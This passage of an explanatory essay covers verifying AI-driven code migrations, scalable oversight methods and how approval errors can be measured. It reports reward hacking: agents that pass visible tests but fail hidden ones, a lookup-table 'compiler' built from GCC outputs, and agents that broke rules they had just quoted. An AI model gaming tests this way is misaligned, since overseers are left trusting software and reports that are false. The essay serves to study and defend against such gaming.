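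Machines will have to do much of the checking. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents were working about six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (Kobie, 2026) describes a service in which agents review code changes and can approve them. Anthropic warns that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

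Automated checking works best when it compares the translation with the source. In another migration in Anthropic's guide, from Python to TypeScript, a script ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and reported every difference. Claude then designed a larger set of tests and ran it on four nights, which exposed small problems that the scenarios had missed. Automation reduces the work of checking, but an AI reviewer without a reference must rely on its own judgement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that AI agents that monitor other agents face the same risks as the agents they monitor.

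Drift caused by ignorance is weak evidence about deliberate deception. A model that confuses ROUNDED with HALF_EVEN makes mistakes where its knowledge is weak, but a system that intended to deceive could put a fault where it expected nobody to test. The detection rates from translation studies would then be too high, by an unknown amount. Those studies also don't measure how often AI systems try to deceive people.

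### When tests become the target

A system can exploit tests without any plan to deceive. When an agent keeps editing code until it passes the tests, or a developer trains a model by rewarding it for passing them, the process favours any code that does well on the tested inputs. A translation that preserves only the tested behaviour scores as well as one that preserves all of the source's behaviour, and it is often easier to write. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score without completing the intended task.

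*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. Agents received a written specification and visible tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding any requirements. For a SQL database, for example, the visible tests checked joins and GROUP BY separately, while a hidden test could use both in one query. The researchers subtracted the pass rate on the hidden tests from the pass rate on the visible tests.

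Nearly all the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests. One SQL database passed 100% of them but only 35% of the hidden tests, because its GROUP BY code couldn't find columns that came from a join. A developer who saw only the visible tests would have thought the database was finished. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps between visible and hidden test scores. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size alone predicted the gap only loosely. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

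In the most extreme case, an agent first wrote a genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. In the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table by running the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and storing the results. The new "compiler" only looked up each program's answer in the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the software that chose between versions kept it because its visible score was higher. A migration agent with access to the source program could do the same by recording that program's outputs for known tests.

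Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate tricks were rare. Far more often, features failed to work together or the program mishandled unusual cases, so their measure includes ordinary mistakes as well as gaming. When they made the visible tests more like the hidden ones, the gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. Better tests help an agent that can write the missing code, but they may not help when the code is too hard for it.

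Training can make gaming more common. Zhao and colleagues cite another 2026 benchmark in which reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results) raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

Instructions help only partly. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents had to set up software that needed a missing component. In one case the tests passed only because the agent had built a replacement. A rule against such replacements made them less common but didn't eliminate them, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted. The samples were small, but the same behavior in a migration could let a payroll program pass its tests with an invented tax table.

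Benchmarks use several defences:

- **Hidden tests** expose stored answers, because the agent never sees the inputs.
- **Inspection of the code** can identify how a program gets its score. Vals AI rejects submissions that contain stored outputs or copied reference files, or that are still in the source language.
- **Monitoring of the test files** reveals whether an agent has edited them. The benchmark EvilGenie combines this with hidden tests and code inspection.
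- **Contradictory tests** conflict with the written specification, so an agent can pass only by breaking the specification. ImpossibleBench uses its pass rate as a measure of cheating.

A migration team can also get the right answers for as many new inputs as it likes by running the source program. After the agent has finished, the team can run both programs on fresh inputs and compare the results. If the agent then uses a failure to repair the translation, those inputs are no longer hidden, and the team needs new ones for its final decision.

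### Scalable oversight

Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes two definitions from the field's main papers. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined the problem as how to use limited human oversight effectively when training AI. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. A migration from COBOL to Java can already fit the second definition if the model knows both languages and the reviewer knows only one.

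In debate, a proposed oversight method, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. In translation, one system could argue that the HALF_EVEN calculation is faithful, and another could cite the balance of $201.00 as a counterexample. The judge would only have to run both programs to check. Without a reference to compare against, the judge has to decide which argument is better, and a persuasive argument may be wrong. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical.

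Other methods divide the work into parts that people can check. In iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, people or AI evaluators answer smaller questions, and their answers contribute to a judgement of the whole. These methods can miss mistakes in how the parts connect, like the loss of the tax between the COBOL paragraphs `CALC-FEE` and `ADD-TAX`.

Process supervision gives feedback on intermediate steps instead of only the final answer. Mistral's team did something similar when it compared intermediate values from a Fortran simulator with those from the C++ version. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds that the method works best in mathematics when each step has an answer that someone can verify, so it needs a reference to check against.

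In research summarized by *The Oversight Game* (2025), weaker AI models could supervise stronger ones in some settings, but this broke down when the difference in ability became too large. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that treats the chance of successful oversight as a function of that difference. This seems better than asking whether oversight works in general. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using these scalable oversight methods in production.

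### Counting the errors that people approve

Translation is useful for this research because the source can reveal afterwards which approvals were mistakes. Let e be the share of translations that are faulty, m the share of faulty ones that the checks miss, and f the share of good ones that the checks wrongly reject. Then:

Undetected errors per approval = e × m / (e × m + (1 − e) × (1 − f))

Suppose that 10% of translations are faulty and that Ferenczi and colleagues' tests never reject a good one. The table uses the share of planted faults that those tests missed, and the rates at which Kaufman and Murali's programmers accepted and rejected assertions.

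| Checks used | Faulty translations missed | Undetected errors per 100 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 |
| Reading the code | 51% | 7.1 |
| Comparing outputs on tests | 52% | 5.5 |
| Both, if their misses are independent | 27% | 3.9 |

The figures are only illustrative because they combine studies of different tasks. Reading and testing may also miss the same faults, such as a wrong rounding rule. If so, doing both would help less than the last row suggests.

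An experiment could measure how often reviewers approve faulty translations. Reviewers would approve or reject translations using a fixed set of checks, without seeing the source's outputs. The researchers would then run source and target on many new inputs and count the mistaken approvals. They could repeat this with an AI debate, a checklist or twice as much time to measure how many errors each addition prevents and how much extra effort it takes. The measured error rates would be minimums, because the final comparison would miss some faults too.

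*READY or Not* (2026) proposes similar measurements for AI agents in companies. It reports reliability, the burden of oversight and operating cost for a particular combination of people and AI, instead of certifying the AI alone. It also warns that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance if the reviewers cannot do the checking.

Even when no single person knows the right answer, it may be possible to estimate how often an AI system is right. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), specialists rule out wrong answers, and a statistical method combines their judgements. Researchers could test such estimates on translations first, because they could check the estimates against the source.

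### Approving a migration

Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* says that agents can now finish a modernization project in months, but that managing the change still determines how fast it goes. The company recommends six steps to define the target, a certificate and a promotion policy (rules for when new code may go into service). This is one vendor's proposal, but any team has to decide what the new system must do, what evidence is sufficient and who may approve the switch.

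The people who depend on the results should decide what counts as an equivalent translation. Engineers can explain that a translation rounds half cents differently, but an accountant has to decide whether that is acceptable. These decisions should be written down before the translation starts, or the team may be tempted to call each awkward difference harmless. Planned improvements are best left until after the old and new systems have been compared. If a bank wants to stop truncating its monthly interest rate to .0041, it can migrate the old behaviour, compare the two systems, and then remove the truncation.

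Whoever repairs the translation should not own the reference, because an agent or a developer under pressure could make a test pass by changing the expected result. The reference's owner needs to preserve the whole source system and approve every change to the test setup. In the TypeScript migration described above, the developer treated any change in behaviour as a bug, which is a good default unless someone has decided that the behaviour should change.

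The team should check the tests before trusting them. Anthropic's guide advises running them on the original code, which should pass, and then on deliberately broken code, which should fail. Breaking the code only by deleting parts of it would leave the team far too confident in the tests. The broken versions also need to include faults in rounding and precision, which Ferenczi and colleagues' tests missed entirely.

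A parallel run provides further evidence, but the decision should account for its limits. If two systems agree on all 6 million transactions over 60 days, they could still differ on as many as about one in 2 million, or about 18 a year at the same volume. That rate may be acceptable for a marketing report but not for pension payments. Rare events such as year-end processing still need separate tests.

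Bank supervisors hold a bank responsible for work done by its suppliers. In December 2022, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB a total of £48.65 million over its 2018 move to a new IT platform, which disrupted services for many customers. They found failures in how the bank managed both the migration and its supplier. Those failures were highly visible, and the move predates today's AI tools, but supervisors would be unlikely to excuse a less visible mistake just because an AI system made it.

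The team should also agree beforehand on what would make it return to the old system. A wrong payment or a login that the old system would have refused may justify going back immediately, while a report with its rows in a different order can be corrected later. Silent drift triggers no alert, so someone has to keep checking for it. One way is to reverse the parallel run after the switch, so that the old system gets copies of the inputs and a program keeps comparing the results, ideally until after the first year-end.

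Returning to the old system becomes harder as the new one stores more data. An employee's pay for the year may have reached 10,050.00, which doesn't fit in the old COBOL field, and empty strings saved in PostgreSQL would turn into NULL on Oracle. A team that wants to be able to return has to test moving the data back as well.
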